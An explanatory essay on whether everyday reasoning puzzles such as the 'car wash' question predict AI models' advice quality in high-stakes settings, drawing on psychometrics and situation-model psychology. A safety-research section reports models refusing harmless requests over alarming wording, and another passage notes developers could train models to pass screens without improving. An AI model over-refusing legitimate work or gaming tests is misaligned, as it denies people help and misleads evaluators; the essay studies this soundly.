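# Can everyday reasoning tests show which AI models will miss consequences in high-stakes advice?

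## The question and the argument behind it

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon wanted to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked four AI chat assistants whether to walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Commenters there argued that large language models, the text-generating programs behind such assistants, cannot infer requirements that people take for granted. They also raised the frame problem, an old puzzle in artificial intelligence about how a machine could tell which unstated facts matter to an action.

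The mistake does little harm, but people took it as a warning because the question is so easy and needs no expertise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that the same structure appears whenever a model gives practical advice. In their examples, the nearby pharmacy may be unable to fill the prescription, and the cheap copy shop may be unable to certify the document. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) found only five models that answered correctly ten times out of ten, and asked how the others would handle business logic. Wunderlich was writing for Opper, which sells tools for running such models and so has a commercial interest in raising this worry. *The Car Wash Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong that bears the site's notice against machine-written work, goes straight from the car to hidden constraints in "critical decisions".

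Some of those decisions already involve models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. The laboratories that build the models set most of their own safety standards, and according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover military decision support. An army or a hospital that wants to run its own check therefore has some reason to consider a question that anyone can mark in a second. It is still unclear whether a model's answers about car washes carry any information about its advice on wars, mergers or medicines.

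### Terms

Consequence-blind reasoning means recommending an action without basing the recommendation on what the action requires or brings about. Only the recommendation matters for this definition, so a model can mention a requirement and still be consequence-blind. In one of Wunderlich's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go into the wash anyway, but then picked walking. This answer was consequence-blind because the requirement had no effect on the choice.

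The definition also has two parts, and the car wash example covers only one of them. The car's presence at the car wash is a hidden prerequisite, an unstated condition that must hold for the action to reach its goal. The other part is what an action causes afterwards, which much high-stakes advice depends on.

An everyday test checks practical reasoning with a question about ordinary life that needs no specialist knowledge. Strategic advice is advice on actions whose results depend on how other people or institutions respond over time. For example, a shop that cuts its prices to win customers has to consider that the shop across the road may cut its prices too. In the military case, CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* lists time, space, force and a shifting political context among the things a useful set of options must account for.

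High-stakes advisory use is a wider category, covering any use in which people act on a model's recommendation and a bad one could kill people, harm their health or lose a great deal of money. A question about drug dosage is high-stakes but not strategic, because the drug does not adapt to the decision.

A screen is a test with a pass mark, which an organisation uses to decide which models may advise. The US Army War College screens human strategists with an oral exam. According to Boyce (2026), students must earn a B or higher in all three components, and those who fail twice go before an academic review board. Boyce proposes the exam as a benchmark for language models, which would test their strategic thinking directly. An everyday screen would instead use questions like the one about the car wash, which are easier to administer, on the theory that they measure some of the same ability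 as the exam.

### Correlation, criterion and validity

Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that tries to measure such things as intelligence, has long used tests to measure hidden qualities and then used the scores to forecast something else. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* reports that researchers have likened AI benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models, to these tests. What follows relies mostly on four ideas from psychometrics.

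Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two measures rise and fall together. Among adults, height and shoe size have a high positive correlation, while height and house number should have one near zero. The calculation starts with how far each person is above or below average on both measures, in units of each measure's standard deviation (its typical spread). The correlation is the average, over everyone, of the product of those two distances. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

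The criterion is the outcome a test should predict. If a bus company gives applicants a map-reading quiz to find drivers who will run on time, its criterion is punctuality in the first year. For a test that screens AI advisers, the criterion is the quality of their high-stakes advice, which is much harder to measure than punctuality, because the bus company can look that up in a log.

Criterion validity is how well scores on the test predict the criterion. The company could hire all its applicants for a year, whatever their quiz scores, and then correlate scores with punctuality. Say the answer is 0.4. (If it hired only those who passed, it would never find out how the rejected applicants would have driven, a difficulty that carries over to models.)

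Incremental validity is what the test adds to prediction beyond measures already available. Suppose the company also has each applicant's mark from the driving test. Those marks correlate 0.5 with punctuality and 0.8 with the quiz. In the best straight-line prediction that uses both, the weight on the quiz, with every measure in standard units, is

$$\beta_{\text{quiz}}=\frac{r_{\text{quiz, punctuality}}-r_{\text{mark, punctuality}}\times r_{\text{quiz, mark}}}{1-r_{\text{quiz, mark}}^{2}}=\frac{0.4-0.5\times 0.8}{1-0.8^{2}}=0.$$

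The quiz predicts punctuality, but it is useless to this company because the driving marks already provide the same information. Even if the quiz's correlation with punctuality matched the driving test's 0.5, adding it would raise the explained share of variation only from 25 to about 28 per cent. Likewise, a real correlation between an everyday test and good advice would not by itself justify the test, because buyers of AI models already have general capability scores from broad benchmarks.

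### The five premises

The argument for screening models with everyday tests needs the following.

1. Everyday failures and strategic failures share a cause.
2. Everyday tests measure that cause.
3. Models that do better on everyday tests give better high-stakes advice, beyond what general capability scores already show.
4. The relation is strong enough to sort the models that an organisation is actually considering.
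5. The relation still holds once the test serves as a gate.

The conclusion rests on premises 3, 4 and 5. Someone could defend a screen on those alone, much as a motor insurer can charge by age without a theory of why young drivers crash. Premises 1 and 2 matter because direct evidence about the quality of strategic advice is hard to get. They give a reason to expect premise 3 to be true, and some justification for applying it to a new model whose advice nobody has yet observed.

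For premise 1, the obvious candidate for a shared cause is that a model bases its answer on a prominent cue, even when the purpose of the action calls for a different one. The cue is a short distance in the car question and might be a show of strength in advice about a rival government. But the two tasks differ in ways that could matter a great deal, since a rival government acts, sometimes because of what the adviser recommended, while the car stays where its owner parked it.

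Premise 2 can fail even if premise 1 is true, because a model can reach the right answer for reasons unrelated to the prerequisite. On its one correct run, Perplexity's Sonar told Wunderlich to drive on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes. Li and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could also pass simply by treating driving as the safe answer. A precedent from psychology is Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' posture. A math-performing horse of that period is the cautionary tale in the episode of Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* where Melanie Mitchell sets out principles for assessing machine cognition. Such assessments can borrow from several decades of research on animals and infants.

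The second clause of premise 3 matters more than it seems to. In *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*, IBM scientist Chris Hay says that the models failing the question are typically smaller ones, or ones with their "thinking" mode switched off. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions with impossible premises hidden among numbers for *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, and likewise found that resistance to such traps closely tracks general reasoning ability. If these factors fully explained the results, the everyday test would be like the map-reading quiz, because a buyer could learn the same thing by looking up the model's size, settings and benchmark scores.

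Premise 4 concerns which models are being compared. Height helps explain who does well at basketball in a school, but explains much less among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Similarly, a test might separate strong models from weak ones in a field of 53 but not help an organisation choose between the best three. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this problem in an exam of elementary questions built at Google. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single attempt, so their scores barely differed. The same five scored from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and close variants of each question. Whether these wider differences match differences in the models' advice is a separate question.

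Premise 5 is about how people respond to a test when its results have consequences. Marina Danilevsky, also of IBM, warned readers that the car wash question would no longer catch the chatbots because it had been all over Reddit. "It's been learned," she said. That happened without a contract at stake. A developer who could lose a sale over an everyday reasoning screen could train a model on thousands of similar questions. If the training fixes whatever causes the failures, the screen remains useful and may even do some good. If it fixes only the answers, scores will rise without any improvement in the model's advice.

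### Rival starting points

People already disagreed about what a silly mistake reveals before they saw the car wash question, and their views affect which of the argument's premises they accept.

Some people think the failures show that the models do not understand the world. This argument predates the car wash example. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, reconstructs it from the writings of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models. On his account, GPT makes ridiculous mistakes that no human would make, and anything able to model the world would not make them. GPT therefore lacks that ability, and more data will only hide the lack. In Scientific American, a scientist who studies human judgement similarly argues that language models imitate an understanding of the world that they do not have. IBM's *How smart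 is machine intelligence?* describes a related experiment, which trained models on routes through New York City and on the board game Othello. The models produced valid directions and moves with high accuracy, but almost all of them failed basic tests of whether they had modelled the city or the game.

This view makes premise 1 easy to accept, since a model with no picture of the world should miss consequences everywhere. Alexander's reply to Marcus disputes that a mistake shows a missing ability. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who did only a little better, and suggested that human world-models are also messy habits of thought that approximate the ideal when they work well. If so, a ridiculous error shows that the approximation failed in one case, but not how often it fails in others.

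Others regard the failures as quirks of wording with no wider meaning. IBM's article on the challenge describes social media users who blamed the testers for an unclear prompt. Danilevsky has some sympathy with them, and isn't surprised that a model fails to know what the questioner wants when the question is deliberately unclear. Those who hold this view can also point to Wunderlich's human comparison, in which more than a quarter of 10,000 respondents chose walking, even though they presumably know how a car wash works.

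Jo's experiment provides the strongest numerical evidence for the wording view, although Jo does not draw that conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the bare question in all 20 trials. It passed 17 of 20 when the prompt made it write out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering. When the prompt instead gave it facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, it passed only 6 of 20. The study covers only one model and one question, but so large a change in the same model's score is hard to explain if the bare failure reflects a fixed incapacity. The gain was also fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up, reports that the same technique scored 100 per cent inside a ten-line prompt but between 0 and 30 per cent inside a 60-line prompt of the kind a commercial product uses. If scores depend this much on phrasing,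 premise 2 is doubtful, because it is unclear what the test measures apart from phrasing.

Wu and colleagues take a position between these two camps. They call the failure one of "elicitation, not competence", meaning that the model has the relevant knowledge but prominent details in the question suppress it. This contradicts the claim that the knowledge is missing. It also gives little support for dismissing the failure as a matter of wording, because knowledge left out of an answer doesn't help the person asking, and a commander or a patient is unlikely to remove the distracting details from a question first.

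A more modest view is that everyday failures are informative only about similar tasks. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks argues that one kind of failure gives no information about another, citing image generators that learned to draw hands with five fingers without getting any better at depicting physically possible scenes. Kelly and colleagues use the related idea of a "jagged frontier", in which a model can manage very hard tasks but fail trivial ones, with no smooth boundary between them. They wrote each seed question to target a single narrow ability, so that a failure would point to that ability.

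People who think this way can accept premise 2 for errands and reject premise 1 for strategy. They might use the car wash question to vet an assistant that plans deliveries. To vet an adviser on sanctions or troop movements, they would want questions on those subjects and examiners who can mark the answers, which is roughly what Boyce's oral exam provides.

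## Situation models and missed consequences

Premise 1 is that everyday failures and strategic failures share a cause. Whether they could share one depends on what foreseeing a consequence involves. Psychologists who study how people understand stories have given the most detailed account of this.

### From wording to situation

Until the early 1980s, many psychologists thought that understanding a text meant building a mental record of the text itself. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, credit two 1983 books with changing this view. In the first, Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch argued that readers also build a situation model, which represents "the events, actions, persons, and in general the situation, a text is about" (quoted by the psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher). In the second, Philip Johnson-Laird proposed much the same idea,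 which he called a "mental model". He gave the example of following a football match, which requires a person to represent a sequence of events in various places, what causes what, and players who have intentions and must obey both the laws of physics and the rules of the game.

Van Dijk and Kintsch distinguished the situation model from two other records that a reader keeps. The surface code is the exact wording, which readers mostly retain only for the latest clause, as Graesser and Zwaan explain. The textbase holds the meaning of what the text states as propositions, each of which is a single complete idea. Nguyen (2024), in *A Review of Mechanistic Models of Event Comprehension*, writes a proposition as a predicate with its arguments, so "a dog chases a cat" becomes chase(dog, cat). The situation model adds what the reader works out from other knowledge. In an example from AURA Lab's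 *model of text comprehension*, a thief flees and police give chase. The reader infers that the police are after the thief because of the theft, although the text never mentions a reason.

The car wash question splits in the same way. Its propositions are roughly want(user, clean car) and near(car wash, user), plus a choice between walk(user) and drive(user). None of them specifies the car's location. A reader who stops at the textbase has a short distance and two ways to cover it, so walking is a sensible answer. Only a reader who pictures the trip will notice that if the user walks, the car stays in the driveway.

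Zwaan and Radvansky also distinguish situation models from schemas, which represent typical situations. A restaurant schema covers the usual props, people and order of events, while a situation model covers a particular lunch at a particular restaurant. Readers use schemas as building blocks for situation models. People presumably have something like a schema for short errands, in which they walk, and walking is good advice for someone buying milk. Answering "walk" to the car wash question looks like applying that schema without modeling the specific trip. This describes the mistake well, but it isn't evidence about what happens inside a language model.

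### What experiments on readers found

A decade before anyone used the term "situation model", Bransford, Barclay and Franks (1972), in *Sentence memory*, played sentences to people and later asked which ones they recognised. Some people heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath them. They often mistakenly recognised a version in which the fish swam beneath "it", meaning the log. People who heard that the turtles rested *beside* the log and a fish swam beneath them rarely made the same mistake.

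The change in wording is identical in both cases, so memory for words can't explain the difference. If the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath the turtles is also beneath the log, so both sentences describe the same scene. But if the turtles are beside the log, the changed sentence puts the fish in a different place. The listeners seem to have remembered the scene and used it to judge the sentences. Rachev ran a Bulgarian replication in 2025 and found no significant effect, but FORRT's replication atlas lists the outcome as uninformative, so it does little to settle whether the original result holds up.

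A 1987 experiment by Glenberg and colleagues, which Zwaan and Radvansky review, supports the same conclusion. People read a story in which John either put on or took off his sweatshirt before going jogging. Two sentences later, the word "sweatshirt" appeared and they had to say whether it had been in the story. They were slower if John had taken the sweatshirt off, even though the word was equally far back in both versions. The readers apparently kept track of what John had with him. The car wash question requires similar tracking, since the car, like the sweatshirt, stays behind when its owner leaves without it.

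Zwaan, Langston and Graesser turned such findings into a more specific theory, the event-indexing model, in *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* (1995), and reported strong support for it from a task in which readers grouped verbs. On this theory, readers break a story into events and file each event under five headings:

- time: when it happens
- space: where it happens
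- causation: what brings it about and what it brings about
- intention: whose goal it serves
- protagonist: who or what takes part

For each new clause, the reader builds a small model of the event and links it to the model of the story so far. Zwaan and Radvansky call this updating. In their example, Peter takes the elevator to the fifth floor and goes to talk to his professor. The second event is easy to add because it involves the same person in the same building at about the same time. It also gives Peter a goal. If he stops to chat with a fellow student on the way, the reader keeps that goal in mind until Peter reaches the professor or gives up.

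Readers don't attend equally to all five. Zwaan and Radvansky found a great deal of evidence that people routinely track causes. They found no strong evidence that people track space without being asked, although people can when the task requires it. The car wash question requires keeping track of where the car is. This may partly explain why more than a quarter of Wunderlich's human respondents chose walking, though the survey didn't test this.

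People also don't always build a situation model when they can. Singer and Halldorson had people read about Terry, who was unhappy with his dental health and phoned the dentist. These readers were then quicker to answer whether dentists require appointments than readers who had read that Terry complained about his dental bill, which suggests that they had been thinking about why he called. When the experimenters told people to proofread the sentences, the difference disappeared. The proofreaders presumably had the same knowledge of dentists, but their task didn't require them to use it.

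### From understanding to foresight

All these readers were making sense of events that an author had already chosen, whereas an adviser has to represent possible future events. Psychologists disagree about how much people predict while reading. According to Nguyen, older theories of text comprehension treat prediction as something readers do only sometimes, for a purpose, while more recent theories of event comprehension treat it as constant.

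Still, the parts of the theory can be put to work on advice. Nguyen describes a relative of the event-indexing model, the causal network model, which sorts the contents of a story into settings, events, goals, attempts, outcomes and reactions. An adviser needs the same parts, but has to supply the outcomes and reactions instead of reading them. This gives five steps:

1. Fix the goal.
2. List what the action requires.
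3. Update the situation to show what the action directly changes.
4. Add the responses of other people and institutions.
5. Compare the result with the goal.

None of the psychologists tested this list as a whole, and a person or a model might reach a good answer without going through it in order. The list is useful for locating failures.

In the car wash example, the goal is a clean car. An adviser can go wrong immediately by substituting a different goal, such as getting the user to the car wash cheaply, and its advice will then be bad even if every later step is correct. To wash the car there, the user and the car must both be at an open car wash. An adviser with the right goal can still fail here by overlooking the need to bring the car. It has another chance to notice when it updates the situation after a walk, because the user is at the car wash and the car is in the driveway. Nobody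 else needs to respond in this example. Finally, an adviser that compares the result with the goal should see that the car is still dirty and change its answer.

Zwaan and Radvansky mention a Dutch saying that warns against selling the bear's skin before shooting the bear. They take it to mean that one shouldn't act before the preconditions for the action have been met. Someone could avoid this mistake either by checking the preconditions or by imagining the buyer arriving to collect the skin, so a question about it is easy for anyone who does either.

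Suppose a government sells a rival most of the special steel that the rival uses for warships. It wants the rival to build fewer warships, and asks an adviser whether to impose an embargo. The goal is harder to identify here, because cutting the rival's steel imports is easily confused with reducing the number of warships, much as reaching the car wash is confused with washing the car. The embargo works only if the government's own steel companies obey it and the rival's stocks are small. If those conditions hold, the direct effect is that the rival has less steel.

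An adviser who stops there will recommend the embargo. But the rival has money and still wants its ships, and steelmakers in a third country want a large customer. The rival signs a contract with them, and they expand their mills. A year later the rival is building as many ships as before, and the government has lost both the sales and the ability to threaten an embargo. Even an adviser who got every earlier step right would miss this without considering what the rival and the third country want, and working out what each would do once the embargo changes its options.

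### How far one theory covers both cases

Part of the difference between the two cases can be written down. Computer scientists often describe a world model, meaning a model of how actions change an environment, as a transition probability. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge*, write it as $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$, taken in situation $s$, leads to situation $s'$. If another party can respond with some action $b$, this becomes

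$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{b}P(b\mid s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

The first factor in the sum is the chance of each response, given what the adviser's side has done. The second is the chance of the result, given both actions. For the car wash, the only possible $b$ is effectively that nothing happens, so the first factor is 1.

Suppose the embargo reduces shipbuilding with probability 0.9 if the rival finds no new supplier, but only 0.1 if it finds one, and that the rival finds one with probability 0.7. The embargo then works with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. An adviser who forgets about new suppliers will put the figure at 0.9. That adviser may understand steel, ships and stocks well, because the error comes entirely from ignoring the chance of a new supplier, which the car question doesn't test. Longer exchanges make matters worse, because four turns with three options each produce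 81 possible sequences.

In principle, situation-model theory can cover all this. Two of its five headings are people and their goals, and Johnson-Laird's example of a football match includes opponents. A reader who understands why the professor looks up when Peter knocks has already linked one person's action to another's. The theory therefore describes fairly well what an adviser on embargoes has to represent, but it gives much less reason to expect that someone who can represent an everyday errand can also represent an embargo.

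One reason to doubt everyday reasoning tests is that understanding a situation depends on knowledge of the subject. In a study by Schneider and Körkel that Zwaan and Radvansky report, children read a text about a soccer match. Third-graders who knew a lot about soccer recalled 54 per cent of its ideas, while seventh-graders who knew little recalled 42 per cent, despite being several years ahead in reading. The younger children could use what they knew about soccer to build a model of the situation, while the older ones had little knowledge to build on. This suggests that a good general reader can build a poor situation model of an unfamiliar subject. An adviser's success with cars and driveways, which everyone knows about, is therefore weak evidence of success with steel markets.

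Mani and Johnson-Laird gave people descriptions of how several objects lay on a flat surface. Some descriptions fitted only one arrangement, while others fitted several. People given the first kind later remembered the gist better and were more likely to falsely recognise sentences that followed from the description but weren't in it, while people given the second kind better remembered the exact words. Zwaan and Radvansky conclude that people combine facts into one situation model only when the facts clearly describe a single situation. The car wash question is like the first kind of description, since the car is either in the driveway or it isn't. Before an embargo, the rival could respond in several ways, so the facts fit several futures. If people fall back on the wording whenever the facts are ambiguous, strategic questions should produce shallow answers more often than questions about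 errands do, even from careful reasoners. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment concerned only the positions of four or five objects.

Abstract language may add to the difficulty. Much strategic advice uses terms that are hard to picture, such as "leverage" and "resolve". Zwaan (2016) proposes that readers use abstract concepts as pointers to connect concrete scenes that come before or after the abstract word. If so, "leverage" helps an adviser only if it points to something specific, such as a steel mill that can or can't find another customer.

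The best evidence on the other side comes from Gernsbacher, Varner and Faust, who tested college students on stories in written, spoken and picture form. Scores on written and spoken stories correlated at 0.92, written and picture stories at 0.82, and picture and spoken stories at 0.72. Zwaan and Radvansky take this to show a general comprehension skill, probably the ability to build a coherent situation model. Premise 1 depends on a skill like that. But the students met the same kind of material in each medium, so these results are much weaker evidence that performance on questions about errands would correlate with performance on questions about sanctions.

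An adviser who loses track of a goal, or who regularly overlooks what an action requires, should have trouble with both cases, because an embargo involves these steps too. Managing these steps doesn't show whether the adviser can predict responses to the embargo. In theory, then, a bad result on an everyday test should be more informative than a good one. But how informative a bad result is depends on whether the adviser overlooks requirements in general or only when a short distance is mentioned.

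### Situation models inside language models

The psychologists inferred situation models from people's memory and reading speed, but researchers can inspect and change a language model's internal workings directly. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) did this in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, using pairs of sentences such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and the same sentence ending in "available". The last word determines whether "he" is Paul or George. Grammar doesn't settle this, so a reader has to know that the caller can succeed or fail and that the person called can be available or not.

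Yamakoshi and colleagues wrote 200 such pairs and counted a pair as passed only if the model preferred the right person in both sentences. Under this paired scoring, a model that ignores the last word gets zero. People passed 94.1 per cent of pairs. GPT-4, then the leading model, passed 51 per cent, or 67.3 per cent when it reasoned step by step. ALBERT, the best model whose inner workings could be inspected, passed only 31.5 per cent.

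Under a second, weaker rule, the last word only had to move ALBERT's preference in the right direction, and it did so in 81.5 per cent of pairs. So in about half of the pairs, the relevant word affected the model, but not enough to change its default choice. Something similar could happen with the car. A model might represent the fact that the car has to come along and become slightly more inclined to recommend driving, but still recommend walking because the short distance affects its answer more.

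To find out how ALBERT got its correct answers, the researchers ran both sentences of a pair through it and swapped its internal representation of one word between the runs, one layer at a time. If the answer changed, that representation had been carrying information that determined the answer. In the early layers, swapping the representation of the deciding word changed the answer. By the middle layers, the information had begun to spread to other parts of the sentence, and from about the ninth layer it affected the two names. When grammar alone could settle the question, because the sentences differed in "they weren't" versus "he wasn't", the information moved more directly from the verb to the pronoun. Swapping in a synonym of the deciding word had no significant effect.

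This suggests that the model combined the deciding word with the rest of the scene, using a pathway partly separate from the one it used for grammar. Yamakoshi and colleagues doubted whether this was a real situation model. The model might have learned only which words go together, such as "tasty" with "pie" rather than "boat". Their further analysis made this unlikely, but they also noted that working out what a pronoun refers to may need only a very small model of the situation. For example, the network did not need to represent where Paul's call took place or what followed from it.

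Updating is a harder test, and later models had trouble with it. In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) used stories that linguists had written for human readers. In one version of a story, Lena "ran" down the stairs, and in the other she "was running" down them. Only the first version establishes that she is now downstairs. Seven models read 16 such stories under 30 variations of the instructions and judged statements about the result of the action.

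| Version of the event | Statement to judge | Expected answer | Models correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed ("ran") | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| Completed ("ran") | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| In progress ("was running") | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| In progress ("was running") | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

The models matched people when the action was complete and fell far behind when it wasn't. De Langis and colleagues think the models rely too heavily on the typical case, in which people who start down a flight of stairs reach the bottom. The choices also included "both" and "can't decide", so a model could lose marks without treating Lena's arrival as a fact. People didn't do especially well either. But the weakness matters for advice, because an action hasn't been completed when an adviser recommends it. A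 government asking about an embargo wants to know whether it will reach its usual end, and an adviser who assumes that it will hasn't answered the question.

The seven models, which included GPT-4o, date from 2024, and far stronger ones have since replaced them, so the percentages are out of date. The method is still useful because it separates updating from general fluency. A model that assumes every action succeeds can't do well on both versions.

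Xie and colleagues split a world model into preconditions, which determine whether an action is possible, and effects, which determine what the world looks like afterwards. In preliminary trials, they found that GPT-4 had knowledge of both but did not necessarily use it when it wrote a plan. They therefore trained one model to list an action's preconditions and another to list its effects, using more than two thousand plans that GPT-4 had helped to produce. A separate component then compared the preconditions with the current situation, so that the check was always made, and updated the situation with the effects.

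They tried this on cooking, where nearly every action depends on an earlier one but the ingredients don't react strategically. The same is true of Paul's phone call and Lena's stairs. These studies give some reason to think that language models partly represent situations but can give answers that don't reflect those representations. They don't show whether a model can represent other people's plans in an embargo. The New York City experiment that IBM described suggests that good answers can come from a poor map, so a correct recommendation doesn't prove that the model represents the situation well.

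### Telling blindness from ignorance and risk appetite

Bad advice about an embargo can have causes other than consequence-blindness. An adviser might not know that the third country makes the right kind of steel, which can be fixed by supplying the fact. If the adviser then changes the recommendation, its reasoning was sound but it lacked information. If it repeats the fact and recommends the same embargo for the same reasons, the problem is consequence-blindness. For the car wash question, the simplest check is to ask separately whether a car has to be at the car wash to get washed. If a model says yes and still tells the user to walk, ignorance of that fact doesn't explain its mistake.

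Differences in values are harder to separate from blindness to consequences, because both can lead to the same recommendation. Suppose the government loses 10 units of whatever it cares about by imposing the embargo, which works with probability 0.34. A government that values fewer warships at 40 expects to gain 13.6, which is more than it loses, so it should go ahead if it is willing to accept an average gain. A government that values them at 20 expects to gain only 6.8, so it shouldn't. But an adviser to the second government who has forgotten about new suppliers will use a probability of 0.9, expect a gain of 18, and recommend the embargo because of that missed consequence.

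Differences in risk appetite create the same difficulty. A cautious government might refuse even a favourable bet if losing the steel trade would ruin it, while a bolder one might accept, without either having missed a consequence.

An examiner can avoid this problem by asking for the forecast separately from the recommendation. The answer to "How likely is the rival to find another supplier within a year?" doesn't depend on anyone's view of warships, and events may eventually show whether the forecast was good. The examiner can also state the goal and the acceptable risk in the question, then change one fact, such as whether another supplier exists. An adviser with fixed values should favour the embargo less if there is another supplier. The car wash question avoids most of this problem because almost everyone would agree that the advice fails if the car stays dirty.

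### The safety-research meaning

AI safety researchers use nearly the same term for a different failure. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) define consequence-blindness as relying on the surface of a request, such as alarming words, instead of the consequences of answering it. Their stock example is a model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, a routine way to stop a program, because the request contains the word "kill".

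They give each request two labels. Semantic risk, $s$, is 1 if the background to the request sounds dangerous and 0 if it doesn't. Outcome risk, $o$, is 1 if a full answer could do real harm. When the labels disagree, a consequence-blind model makes one of two errors:

$$(s,o)=\begin{cases}(0,1)&\Rightarrow\text{the model answers a harmful request}\\(1,0)&\Rightarrow\text{the model refuses a harmless one.}\end{cases}$$

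To test for this, Wu, Quan and colleagues wrote 600 requests on subjects from gene editing to lockpicking. The requests came in 150 groups of four, covering every combination of harmful or harmless content and mild or alarming wording. All twelve open models tested answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. Models that answered fewer harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. Llama-3-8B, for instance, answered 18 per cent of the harmful requests with mild wording and refused 65 per cent of the harmless requests with alarming wording.

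"Blindness" is a strong word for these results. Llama-3-8B refused 65 per cent of the harmless but alarming requests, but it answered the other 35 per cent, about twice its rate for the harmful but mild ones. A model that responded only to wording would have answered the mild requests more often. All twelve models answered the harmless requests more often, so the likely outcome of a request affected how each model responded, though for some the difference was small.

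The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the internal states of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, using only requests where wording and outcome agreed. They then applied it to requests where the two disagreed. The classifier separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in the middle layers, but its accuracy fell in the later layers. They concluded that the model encodes the difference without consistently acting on it. This resembles the gap that Xie and colleagues noticed between knowing a precondition and using it in a plan. However, the outcome label depends entirely on the question sentence, so the classifier could have learned to recognise dangerous questions without the model having worked out any consequence.

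In both meanings of consequence-blindness, a model gives more weight to a prominent feature of the text than to what would happen. Safety researchers consider the consequences of the model answering, and the correct response may be to refuse. But when the model is an adviser, the relevant consequences are those of the user taking the advice, and refusing to discuss the embargo would not help the government.

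They may also have different causes. In IBM's article on the car wash question, Chris Hay associated failure with small models and with models whose "thinking" mode was off. But on the safety test, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B did worse than the ordinary version. It refused 57 per cent of the harmless requests against 38, though it answered slightly fewer of the harmful ones, 18 per cent against 20. This is only one pair of models, but if extra reasoning reduces one kind of failure and increases the other, a buyer can't use a model's score on the safety test to predict whether it will answer the car wash question correctly.

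## Everyday questions with a hidden prerequisite

Premise 2 is that everyday tests measure whatever makes a model overlook consequences. Researchers have now studied the car wash question and similar questions closely enough to check this premise, at least for errands.

### One question, 53 models

In February 2026, Wunderlich gave 53 models the car wash question with no other instructions. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and fill in a field for its reasoning. Eleven chose driving, the right answer. Wunderlich then asked every model the same question ten more times. Five of the 11 chose driving every time, two chose it eight times, and GPT-5 chose it seven times. Another 12 models chose it between one and six times, and the other 33 never did.

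Repeating the question changed which models looked competent. Perplexity's Sonar got the single run right by citing the pollution from producing food. It made the same argument in all ten reruns but recommended walking each time. GLM-4.7 failed the single run but got six of the ten reruns right. A buyer who asked only once would have preferred Sonar to GLM-4.7, the better model. Asking ten times is an improvement, but a model that gets all ten right could still have a fairly high failure rate.

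Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, scored ten out of ten, while the newer and larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored four. Flash Lite may have inferred that the car has to come along, or it may just default to driving as the safe answer.

The data company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5 per cent chose driving. Wunderlich writes that this beats 48 of the 53 models, but by the article's scores it beats 46, since seven models got at least eight out of ten. The human and model scores also measure different things. Each person answered once, so 71.5 per cent is the share of people who got it right, while GPT-5's seven out of ten reflects how often a single model gave different answers to the same question.

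Some wrong answers may arise because the question doesn't specify where the car is. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which is sensible if the car is already there. Other answers make no sense wherever the car is. In Opper's *1x run results*, Claude 3.5 Haiku recommends walking partly because it will let the user "easily transport your car to the wash". Jo's experiment is better evidence that ambiguity isn't the main problem, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually failed even when the prompt put the car in the driveway. After each of the model's 20 failures on the bare question, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself 19 times. The follow-up was a leading question, but the model evidently didn't need to be told where the car was to correct itself.

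Opper has a commercial interest in these results, but it published the answers from every run, so anyone can check the scores.

### How distance changes the answer

A language model picks each word from a list of probabilities. With an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download, researchers can read those probabilities directly. Li and colleagues, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University, did this with seven such models. They gave each model the car wash question, cut straight to the point where it would state its answer, and calculated

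$$s=\log p(\text{walk})-\log p(\text{drive}).$$

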